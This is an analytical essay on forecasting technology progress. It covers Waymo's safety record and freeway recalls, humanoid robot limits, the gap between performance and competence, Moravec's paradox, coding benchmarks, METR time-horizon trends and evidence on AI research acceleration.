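Waymo publishes crash data for Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles there without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports that they had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than human drivers covering the same distance in the same places.

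These percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers, and about three serious crashes, compared with about 58. With only three serious crashes, chance could have made the result look better than it is. But even the unfavourable end of a 95% confidence interval corresponds to about nine serious crashes, still 85% fewer than 58. The data cannot settle Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths, because human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance at the national rate they used, and Waymo's page does not separate deaths from serious injuries.

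Waymo has an interest in the result, but it has to report its crashes to the federal road safety regulator, it publishes the data behind its figures, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. It also adjusts the human crash rate for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such adjustment for serious crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so some of the rear-end crashes will be people driving into Waymo cars.

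The more serious limits are that the human figures leave out freeways and that the five areas have hardly any snow. Analysts also object that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The record is therefore strong evidence about city streets in warm places but weak evidence about freeways in snowy winters.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so results from older miles may not reflect how its current cars perform. This is a fair objection to a running total. About four-fifths of the 271.3 million miles date from before April 2026, so a recent change for the worse would barely affect the average.

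#### The freeway suspension

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. It paused them nationwide in May 2026 after cars entered construction zones, and gradually resumed them from late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless freeway driving, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its cities.

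The recalls followed at the end of the month. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled to them by hand. Waymo had already corrected the hand-signal fault with a software update. It has no lasting remedy for the closed-lane fault, so for now it has removed the cars' ability to use freeways. The company counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

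None of those 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, so none would appear in a count of injury crashes. The incidents don't contradict the good record on city streets, but one measure of safety isn't enough, because a car that drives past cones towards a road crew has failed even if everyone gets out of the way.

Waymo has had to withdraw motorway driving, the kind of driving that Dickmanns demonstrated first. A 1987 computer could keep a car in its lane at speed, but 39 years later some cars still fail to notice that workers have closed the lane and the usual rules no longer apply. The demonstration was real, but it covered only the situations that make up nearly all motorway driving, and a product also has to handle rare ones such as lane closures.

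The history is consistent with Brooks's rule that reaching 99.9% takes "at least ten years", a minimum that is easy to satisfy. The San Francisco service that he described in January 2025 came about 17 years after the 2007 race and about 37 years after Dickmanns's van. The rule is hard to test more closely because Brooks doesn't say what the 99.9% is a percentage of. A claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, just as a forecast needs a resolution criterion. Counting only injury crashes as failures, Waymo has about one in every 1.5 million miles, which is far better than 99.9% whether one counts by the mile or by the ride. But Brooks's own rides suggest that the same cars fall far short if a failure means not stopping at the passenger's front door.

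### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage than driverless cars. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks lists their main weaknesses. They grasp objects slowly, usually with a simple pinch. Their batteries last minutes rather than hours, and they can't recharge themselves. They need a person's help to get up after a fall, and it isn't safe to stand near them while they walk. A two-minute video can hide most of these weaknesses, because it ends before the battery runs out and the makers can cut it before the robot falls.

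Brooks goes further and writes that many companies' robots have not demonstrated any practical work, but this isn't true of the whole industry. In June 2024, Agility Robotics announced a multi-year contract to supply its two-legged Digit robots to a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, where they move plastic crates. The robots do paid work there, but only one narrow task, and away from the public.

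The makers themselves have become more cautious, even though they have reason to sound confident. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025 in which Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the company had been trying to work out how to make "a humanoid robot that does useful work". Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, said that today's humanoids were "not yet well defined products" and compared them to the Newton, a hand-held computer that became one of Apple's best-known failures.

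Sales figures can hide the difference between a demonstration and a deployment almost as well as a video can. A maker may ship a robot to a university laboratory, a showroom, a firm that rents out dancing robots for events, or a factory trying one for a month. All of these count as shipments, but none shows that the robot does a job well enough for a customer to keep paying for it. Better evidence would be the number of hours robots work for customers, or audited revenue from that work. If a maker reports only shipments and orders, a reader should ask how many of the robots shipped last year are still working.

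Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, provides an example of such evidence. It delivered thousands of its Baxter and Sawyer robots to factories between 2012 and 2018. One Sawyer in an Oregon factory had run for 35,236 hours when it shut down in late 2025, the equivalent of four years of continuous work. A single long-lived robot isn't evidence of how long most of them lasted, and Brooks has an interest in mentioning it. Rethink also closed in 2018, so making useful robots did not guarantee a successful business.

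### When a demonstration quickly becomes a product

Some demonstrations do turn into products within months, particularly in software. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview", and people soon began to use it for their work. They could start quickly because the program that had impressed them was the same one they could use. The company did not have to build a factory or send an engineer to each customer, although it needed many computers.

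AI coding assistants are a better test, because mistakes in code matter. When Brooks first tried ChatGPT, for a programming job on a new type of Apple computer, it gave him detailed instructions that relied on functions that did not exist. A reader who applied his ten-year rule to that experience would have expected reliable assistants in the 2030s. But by January 2026, Brooks was praising their "rapid evolution" over the previous year or so and wrote that they no longer gave programmers the same sort of trouble. His praise is stronger evidence of progress because he is sceptical about much of AI.

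His failed attempt also suggests why progress could be so fast. The false instructions did no damage because another program, the linker, immediately reported that the functions were missing. Programmers have many such checks, and an assistant can run them, read the error and try again. This is the second try that raised the chance of completing the 100-step task from 37% to 99%. A coding assistant can therefore be useful even if it often makes mistakes, as long as the checks catch them, but mistakes that pass every check remain a danger.

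A robot can benefit in the same way if its failures do little harm and are easy to detect. A warehouse robot that drops a sturdy parcel can pick it up again, and a robot vacuum cleaner that misses a patch of floor can return the next day. A robot that helps an elderly person out of bed may injure them the first time it fails. Before applying either Brooks's rule or the example of ChatGPT to a new machine, a reader should ask who or what will notice when it fails, and how much harm it can do before then.

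## Inferring general ability from success at one task

Forecasts often infer too much from a robot's success at one task. Folding 300 shirts in a row under fair conditions shows that a robot can fold shirts, but not that it can sort the washing, find the right drawer or notice a torn sleeve. People naturally expect these abilities too, because a person who folds shirts well has them. Brooks calls this confusing performance (what a system did on one task) with competence (the wider ability that a person doing it would have).

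### Where the inference goes wrong

The reasoning has three steps:

1. The machine did X.
2. A person who can do X can also do Y.
3. So the machine can do Y, or soon will.

The error enters at step 2. It is usually true, but only of people, and the conclusion needs it to be true of machines.

In MIT Technology Review, Brooks gives an everyday case where the inference works. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions, we assume she can also tell us how to pay on the bus, which is a good guess because she learned both by living there. His other example is a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. Anyone who can say what the photograph shows can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, whether it is edible and whether a three-month-old baby can play. In 2017 a computer could produce the same caption but could not answer those questions,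 or even take them as input, because all it could do was label pictures.

The person and the program learned to caption the photograph in different ways. A person learns what a Frisbee is by seeing, throwing and dropping Frisbees, and can answer the other questions from the same experience. The program learned from a large collection of labelled photographs, which link certain shapes and colours to the word "Frisbee" but contain almost no information about babies or digestion. A reader can therefore ask what else a person who succeeded at a task could do, and whether anyone has tested the machine on those things. If nobody has, the next best check is whether the training that taught the machine the first task would also have taught it the others.

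A test's name can lead people to infer a broad ability from a high score. Mitchell lists several benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that researchers named after broad human skills, such as the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset. By 2021 the best programs had outscored people on them, and one headline was that computers were getting better than humans at reading. A person with those scores would be a good reader, but the same can't be assumed of a program, because the tests covered only limited versions of the skill and many allowed a program to find the right answer from statistical patterns without learning the skill.

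Sceptics can make the reverse mistake and assume that a machine which fails at something easy must also fail at something hard. *The First-Step Fallacy*, Bergstrom and West's online lesson about language models (programs such as ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text), describes asking Google in January 2025 what $50 an hour comes to in a year. Google's AI summary gave an average of $67,254, but 40 hours a week for 52 weeks comes to $104,000. Bergstrom and West traced the wrong figure to a poor website and used it to show that the system could not tell good sources from bad ones. We would not expect a person who accepted the wrong answer to be any good at advanced mathematics, but it would have been badly wrong to conclude the same about language models.

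### The first-step fallacy

Someone who knows exactly how limited a machine is can still misjudge what it will lead to. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming this error the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus defines it, in a passage Mitchell quotes, as the belief that researchers are steadily "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". On this view, even a trivial improvement to a program brings AI closer.

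Mitchell's examples include the chess computer Deep Blue, which people hailed as the first step of an AI revolution, and the language model GPT-3, which someone called a "step toward general intelligence". The description was misleading for Deep Blue, because its skill at searching through chess positions did not carry over to much else. It was more accurate for GPT-3, because ChatGPT came directly out of the same line of models. Readers could not have distinguished the two cases by the wording alone.

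Dreyfus also accused Brooks of the fallacy. In the 1980s Brooks built insect-like robots that responded directly to their sensors without using an internal model of the world. In the early 1990s he moved on to Cog, a humanoid that was supposed to speak, handle objects by sight and protect itself. Dreyfus wrote that Cog had achieved none of its goals and was already in a museum. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had worked on the project, told him that Cog had been making progress on every goal, but more slowly than expected, and blamed a lack of graduate students. Dreyfus thought the real mistake was to assume that human intelligence lies on a continuum with that of insects, so that a slightly more complex insect is partly a person. He was probably right that this work would not lead to human intelligence. But Cog may have been an early step towards more modest robots, since Brooks's group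 built six more humanoids and his company later sold thousands of simpler ones to factories.

Every technology that works had a feeble early version, so to show that a "first step" leads nowhere, a critic has to name an obstacle that further improvement of the same kind will not overcome. Dreyfus did this in 1965 by pointing to the ambiguity of human language and the importance of context. Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 2*, a blog post based on the 2014 paper's research, credits him with often being right for the right reasons. But Dreyfus also wrote that "the boundary may be near", and he did not foresee that researchers would invent new methods to overcome the obstacles he had identified.

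One commenter on the post was less impressed and compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock. Someone who rejects every ambitious forecast can build up a good record if most of them fail, just as a program that always answers "A" will be right 75% of the time if three-quarters of the items belong to class A. Armstrong replied, fairly, that Dreyfus was different because he gave reasons for his predictions.

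The dispute now centres on language models. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun said before leaving Meta that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", meaning by making language models larger and training them on more data. This is more useful than a general complaint about hype, because LeCun specifies which method he says will fall short. Language models could become extremely good at many things without refuting his claim.

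### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance" on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. If he was right, that is another reason to distrust step 2. A task that is simple for people may be harder for a machine than one people find hard, so it is a mistake to assume that a machine that has mastered the hard task can easily do the simple one.

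Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been improving their senses and movements for about a billion years, so people see and walk without noticing how much work their brains are doing. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, it is not very difficult in itself and only seems so because people are still bad at it.

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, objects that nobody has tested the claim. A proper test would need a fair sample of tasks, but AI researchers mostly discuss the interesting ones. Suppose there were 400 tasks, with 100 easy for both people and machines, 100 hard for both, 100 easy only for people and 100 easy only for machines. Knowing how hard a task was for people would not help predict how hard it was for machines. But if researchers ignored the 200 tasks that are easy for both or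 hard for both, every remaining task would fit the paradox.

*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, an online essay, similarly argues that we easily forget results that match our expectations. For example, single-digit arithmetic is easy for both people and computers, and the essay lists protein folding as hard for both. The second example is outdated, since Mitchell already named protein folding as one of deep learning's major advances in 2021.

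Moravec's paradox is also a poor guide to when machines will acquire an ability. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until around 2012, when deep learning greatly improved machines' performance. The main ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book. In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. People who treat the paradox as a permanent ranking of what machines find hard may therefore be falsely reassured, particularly about robots.

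Moravec's paradox has nevertheless done better than its critics might have expected. AI as Normal Technology observed that, taken literally, the paradox implies that machines will automate scientific research before they can fold clothes. Ten months later, an AI had helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, while Brooks reported in his last scorecard that humanoid robots still grasped objects painfully slowly. That is the order the paradox suggests, although mathematics is only a small part of science and one pair of tasks is not a fair sample for testing it.

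### The Frisbee questions and the Riemann hypothesis

Language models that accept pictures can now answer all of Brooks's questions about Frisbees. His claims about image-labelling programs remain true of those programs, but they would have misled a reader who took them as a guide to the next ten years of AI. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks concedes that language models were far better at answering general questions than anyone had expected so soon, and that they managed this without the experience of the physical world that researchers had thought essential.

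These models have a wide range partly because they learn from text. People have written about Frisbees as toys, as sports equipment and as things that dogs chew, so text about Frisbees contains answers that labelled photographs leave out. For questions that people have discussed in writing, it is now often reasonable to infer that a model that can do X can also do Y.

Mathematics is a harder case, because no text contained the answer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities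 certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

This is awkward for Bergstrom and West, whose first example of the first-step fallacy was the belief that language models "can't do math yet, but they will only get better". They were right that past progress did not guarantee more, and they expected the models to improve somewhat. But they argued that the models would soon run into serious problems, because developers would run out of human writing and have to train them on text from other models. They compared the result to photocopying a photocopy a hundred times.

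That argument is much weaker in mathematics. A proof checker can reject every faulty proof, and the correct ones are sound training material whoever wrote them. AI as Normal Technology suggests that a lack of such fast, accurate feedback may limit machine reasoning. A chess program can play millions of games and get each result immediately, but nothing can grade millions of legal arguments in the same way. If this is right, the proof is good evidence about other problems whose solutions a computer can check, but much weaker evidence about law or running a company. The proof does count against the essay's broader suggestion that machines reason well only in closed domains such as chess, because mathematics has no fixed list of ideas to try, even though the rules for checking a proof are fixed.

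Brooks's 2017 statement that AI systems are "incredibly narrow" is no longer true of the leading language models. A single model can describe a photograph, answer questions about it and write a working program. His next sentence, "Human-style generalizations do not apply", is still more accurate, because the models' abilities are broad but uneven, with different gaps from a person's.

### Test scores and real programming work

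Programming shows this unevenness clearly, because researchers have measured two abilities that usually go together in an experienced programmer: fixing a bug so that the program passes its tests, and fixing it in a way that the people responsible for the program will accept.

SWE-bench Verified, long one of the most important coding benchmarks, measures only the first. It gives an AI real problems from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and runs automatic tests on the result. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They either accepted each one or requested alterations because it didn't work, broke other code or was badly written. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would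 get rejected*, they would not have accepted about half of the changes that had passed the tests.

The same maintainers also judged 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore reports its results as a percentage of that baseline, so an approval rate of 34% would count as 50%. Without this correction, readers would be comparing the AI with a programmer whose work reviewers always approve. A change sent back for alterations may also still be accepted later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that human changes often take shape through long exchanges between contributors and maintainers.

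OpenAI's main concern is that benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. The tests in these projects check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that also works.

Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, has built a benchmark based on the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first to measure whether a maintainer would accept the code. The grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers, which cover whether the change works, breaks anything else, and follows the project's style and conventions (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, the best model scored 13.4% on its hardest problems, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026).

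Cognition released a new version in *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). This shows that the best models still often fall short of a standard that is stricter than passing the tests. Cognition chose difficult problems, so the score does not mean that maintainers would reject half of an AI's everyday work. The two versions are also different benchmarks, so the scores do not show that models improved from 13% to 49% in five months. To estimate how much checking an AI's code will need, a manager should look at this kind of score, and preferably at how often the company's own reviewers send the code back.

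### The dispute over robot hands

The gap between performance and competence is widest when robots handle objects. A person who can fold a towel can also find a key at the bottom of a bag, but a robot trained to fold towels may be able to do nothing else. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, has proposed fifteen tasks for humanoid robots, all of which an eight-year-old could do. In one, the robot must hang up a man's shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out, and fasten at least one button. In another, it must clean peanut butter off its own hand.

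Brooks argues that today's humanoids will not learn this kind of dexterity because their makers are collecting the wrong data. Two of these makers, Figure and Tesla, plan to train their robots mainly on videos of people doing everyday tasks. Video records how hands move but not what they feel. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

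Brooks's second argument is that machines learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from huge amounts of data only after engineers had put that data into a helpful form. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch, store it and play it back. Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. Their makers train them to go straight from sensor readings to the next movement, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

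The companies reply that a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does, so skills can transfer directly from what Figure calls "everyday human video". They can also cite progress in training robots by imitation. Holson reports that researchers now record a person steering a robot through a task of 10 to 30 seconds, hundreds of times, and train a neural network to imitate the recordings. This lets robots handle towels and other things that can crumple in countless ways. The companies are betting that much more data will improve robots' dexterity as it improved language models. They might be right, because by Brooks's own account, experts had thought that physical experience was essential for language too.

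The match experiment is weaker support for Brooks than it first appears. The woman still lit the match without feeling in her fingertips, so that feeling made the task quicker but wasn't necessary. Unlike a robot, she could feel forces in the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice. But a robot that took 28 seconds to do a job that takes a person seven could still be useful if it worked all night.

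Teleoperation is a better way to tell which tasks need much touch. If a person can fold a towel through a robot that sends back pictures but almost no sense of touch, folding a towel does not require much touch. Holson explains that a simple pinch is enough for towels and T-shirts, and that an error of one to three centimetres doesn't matter. Brooks's argument is much stronger for tasks that people cannot do through such a robot, which probably include fastening a small button.

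Some researchers are trying to supply the missing data. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a device that holds a robot hand parallel to a person's own hand, about ten centimetres away. The robot's fingers move when the person's do. Sensors record what the robot hand touches, and the person feels the forces at its joints. The work won a best paper award at a robotics workshop in 2025. Brooks calls it a step beyond visual data, but still far from capturing everything a human hand does. His disagreement with Figure and Tesla is therefore mostly about learning from video. He is much less sure that learning itself is the wrong approach, and he admits in his January 2026 scorecard that this part of his argument may not hold up.

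Brooks has a commercial interest here, because his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money. But he also reports that suction grippers, which do not resemble human hands, have become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles, and he accepts that visual data alone might be enough to train them. A machine that moves parcels in a warehouse does not need to button a shirt. Forecasters should list the tasks in such a job and check which of them a machine has done, since the job may require far less than human competence.

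Brooks predicted in 2018 that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040, but his argument that robots need touch data to learn dexterity could be disproved sooner. He would be wrong if a robot trained only on video could do most of Holson's tasks in a home it had never seen, with shirts and jars it had not practised on. A video of the robot folding another towel would not be enough to settle this.

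## Assuming that a trend will continue, or that it will stop

Figure and Tesla expect robot hands to improve with more data because language models did. Many forecasts similarly assume that something growing quickly will keep growing quickly, a habit Brooks called "exponentialism" in his MIT Technology Review essay. Predicting that fast growth must soon level off also requires guessing the shape of a curve, and the prediction can be wrong by just as much.

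### Two curves that start out the same

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period of the same length. If it starts at 1 and doubles every year, its size after *t* years is

> *x*(*t*) = 2ᵗ

Most real quantities eventually meet a limit. The standard formula for growth from 1 towards a ceiling *K* is the logistic curve:

> *x*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × 2⁻ᵗ)

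On this curve, the growth rate is proportional to the share of the ceiling that is still unused. At first nearly all of the ceiling is unused, so the quantity almost doubles each year. Near the ceiling, it hardly grows.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five years the curves differ by at most 3%, and few measurements of a technology are that accurate. After 15 years one is more than 30 times as high as another. The lowest curve falls clearly behind only after it has reached a large fraction of its ceiling, which is too late to be useful as a warning. Forecasters therefore need evidence other than early data to choose between the curves.

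### Why iPod storage stopped growing and Moore's law lasted

When Brooks was raising money for his laboratory at MIT, he showed sponsors how much storage they could get in an iPod for $400 or less. It was 10 gigabytes in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. He extended the curve and asked what people would do with so much memory in their pockets. Doubling every year would have produced a 160,000-gigabyte iPod by 2017. The best iPhone that year, which cost much more than $400, had 256 gigabytes. Doubling every year slightly overstates the earlier trend, because the four doublings took five years. At that slower pace, the 2017 iPod would have had about 41,000 gigabytes, which is still 160 times as much as the iPhone had.

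According to Brooks, the growth in iPod storage stopped because an iPod could now hold any reasonable person's music, photos and videos, and nobody had a reason to pay for more. Engineers still had ways to store more data, so a forecaster who studied only the hardware would not have predicted that the growth would stop.

Moore's law lasted much longer. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a microchip would double every year. His prediction was only about components, although people now cite it as if it covered computers in general, or even AI. Brooks attributes the law's long life to digital circuits needing only to show whether an electrical charge is present. A smaller component can show this as clearly as a larger one, so engineers could keep shrinking them. The limit comes when a component holds so few electrons that quantum effects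 interfere, and Brooks thought in 2017 that silicon chips had reached it.

Even this famous success would have misled anyone who expected the original pace to continue. The doubling time gradually lengthened from one year to more than two. Over 50 years, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by about a million billion, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about 34 million.

### Three tests

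A reader can ask three questions about any trend in a forecast:

1. What mechanism drives it, and what would make that mechanism stop?
2. Is the measured quantity the one that matters?
3. Would the trend have held if history had gone differently?

The iPod forecast fails on the first question, because the growth depended on buyers who wanted more space. Quantum computing shows why the second is needed. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks notes that the largest number a digital quantum computer had factored doubled 31 times in 23 years. That growth is exponential, but progress toward breaking codes is measured by the number's length in bits, which rose only from 4 to 35. Breaking the codes in commercial use would require factoring numbers of at least 1,024 bits. Brooks concludes that reaching that length at this rate could take centuries. His conclusion is also an extrapolation, and better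 error correction could overturn it.

The third question comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who call it a check of "counterfactual resiliency". They devised it for trends that people extend without knowing what causes them. In one of their examples, the economist Robin Hanson treats the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions and uses their timing to predict the next one. But the industrial revolution might have started among the ancient Greeks, or much later if Europe had lacked coal. If the dates could easily have been different, the pattern in them is weak evidence about the next date.

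Moore's law does better on this check. Armstrong and colleagues find it hard to imagine a history that would reliably have broken the trend while modern civilisation survived, except perhaps one without a free market. Kurzweil used the law as a main input to his forecasts, so this result also bears on them. The check relies on imagined histories, so it cannot prove much. Its inventors offer it mainly as a way to find out where two people disagree.

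### The length of tasks that AI can complete

One of the most quoted charts in AI forecasting comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its tasks, most of which involve software. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and calls this the model's 50% time horizon.

The term "time horizon" is easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in two hours. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

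The horizon has grown exponentially, but the measured pace depends on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision published in January 2026, gives three doubling times. The last column of the table projects a year of growth at each rate, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
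| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

Forecasts from the same chart can therefore differ almost fivefold after one year. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's earlier set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, published a forecast based on this trend on 14 January 2026. The long-run pace implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up, and gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. Cotra had expected the trend to continue at roughly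 its old pace, and even that proved too cautious.

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so nobody can score the forecast precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its set that would take a person eight hours or more. Cotra also doubts that the measure means much for very long tasks, since a team can divide a month's work into shorter pieces.

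METR responded with harder tasks in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

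#### Is it measuring the right thing?

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour. Some of the rapid growth between them probably came from crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, but that cannot explain the growth from one hour to 12.

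The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares estimates derived from the chart with data OpenAI and Google have released on their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates for the same models were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam converted scores on another index into time horizons, and some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But the conclusion that the estimates are too long fits other evidence. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

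If the gap stays at a factor of 33, it only delays the forecast. Thirty-three is about five doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, real work would follow the same curve as the chart roughly 22 months later. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which would be a more serious problem. OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the chart will be a poor guide to real work at any date, but four months is very little data.

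#### What drives it?

Much of the recent growth seems to come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a computer grades its answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up around the time companies began to use this method heavily. One of its four measures, a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The new training has not focused on those conditions.

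The dispute is over whether the speedup in AI progress was a single gain or the first of several. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company has sped up twice. On this view, Anthropic's speedup came later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

Alternatively, AI may have begun to speed up AI research, in which case each improvement would help produce the next. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI probably caused much of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence. Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of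 the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If each company gets only one doubling of speed, progress stays fast but does not become explosive. A second clear acceleration at either company would be evidence that the gains compound.

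The two companies also help with the third question, because they are the closest thing we have to two runs of history. Both improved throughout, so the upward trend does not seem to depend on one company's luck. Their accelerations came more than a year apart, though, so luck does seem to affect the exact pace in any one year. This evidence supports a forecast that AI will handle considerably longer tasks in two years much better than it supports a forecast of the month when AI will handle 1,000-hour tasks.

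### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Before reinforcement learning, a language model is pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability a model typically gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterward.

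Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. These are formulas, fitted to earlier models, that relate loss to the computing power used in training:

> *L* = *L*₀ + *A* / *C*ᵃ

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power, *L*₀ is a floor that the loss cannot go below, and *A* and *a* are positive constants. Every tenfold increase in computing power removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the floor. If that fraction were a half, and the first increase cut the loss by 0.2, the next would cut it by 0.1 and the one after by 0.05. The loss levels off towards a floor as growth can level off towards a ceiling, and a forecaster who trusted this formula would have expected smaller gains in 2026.

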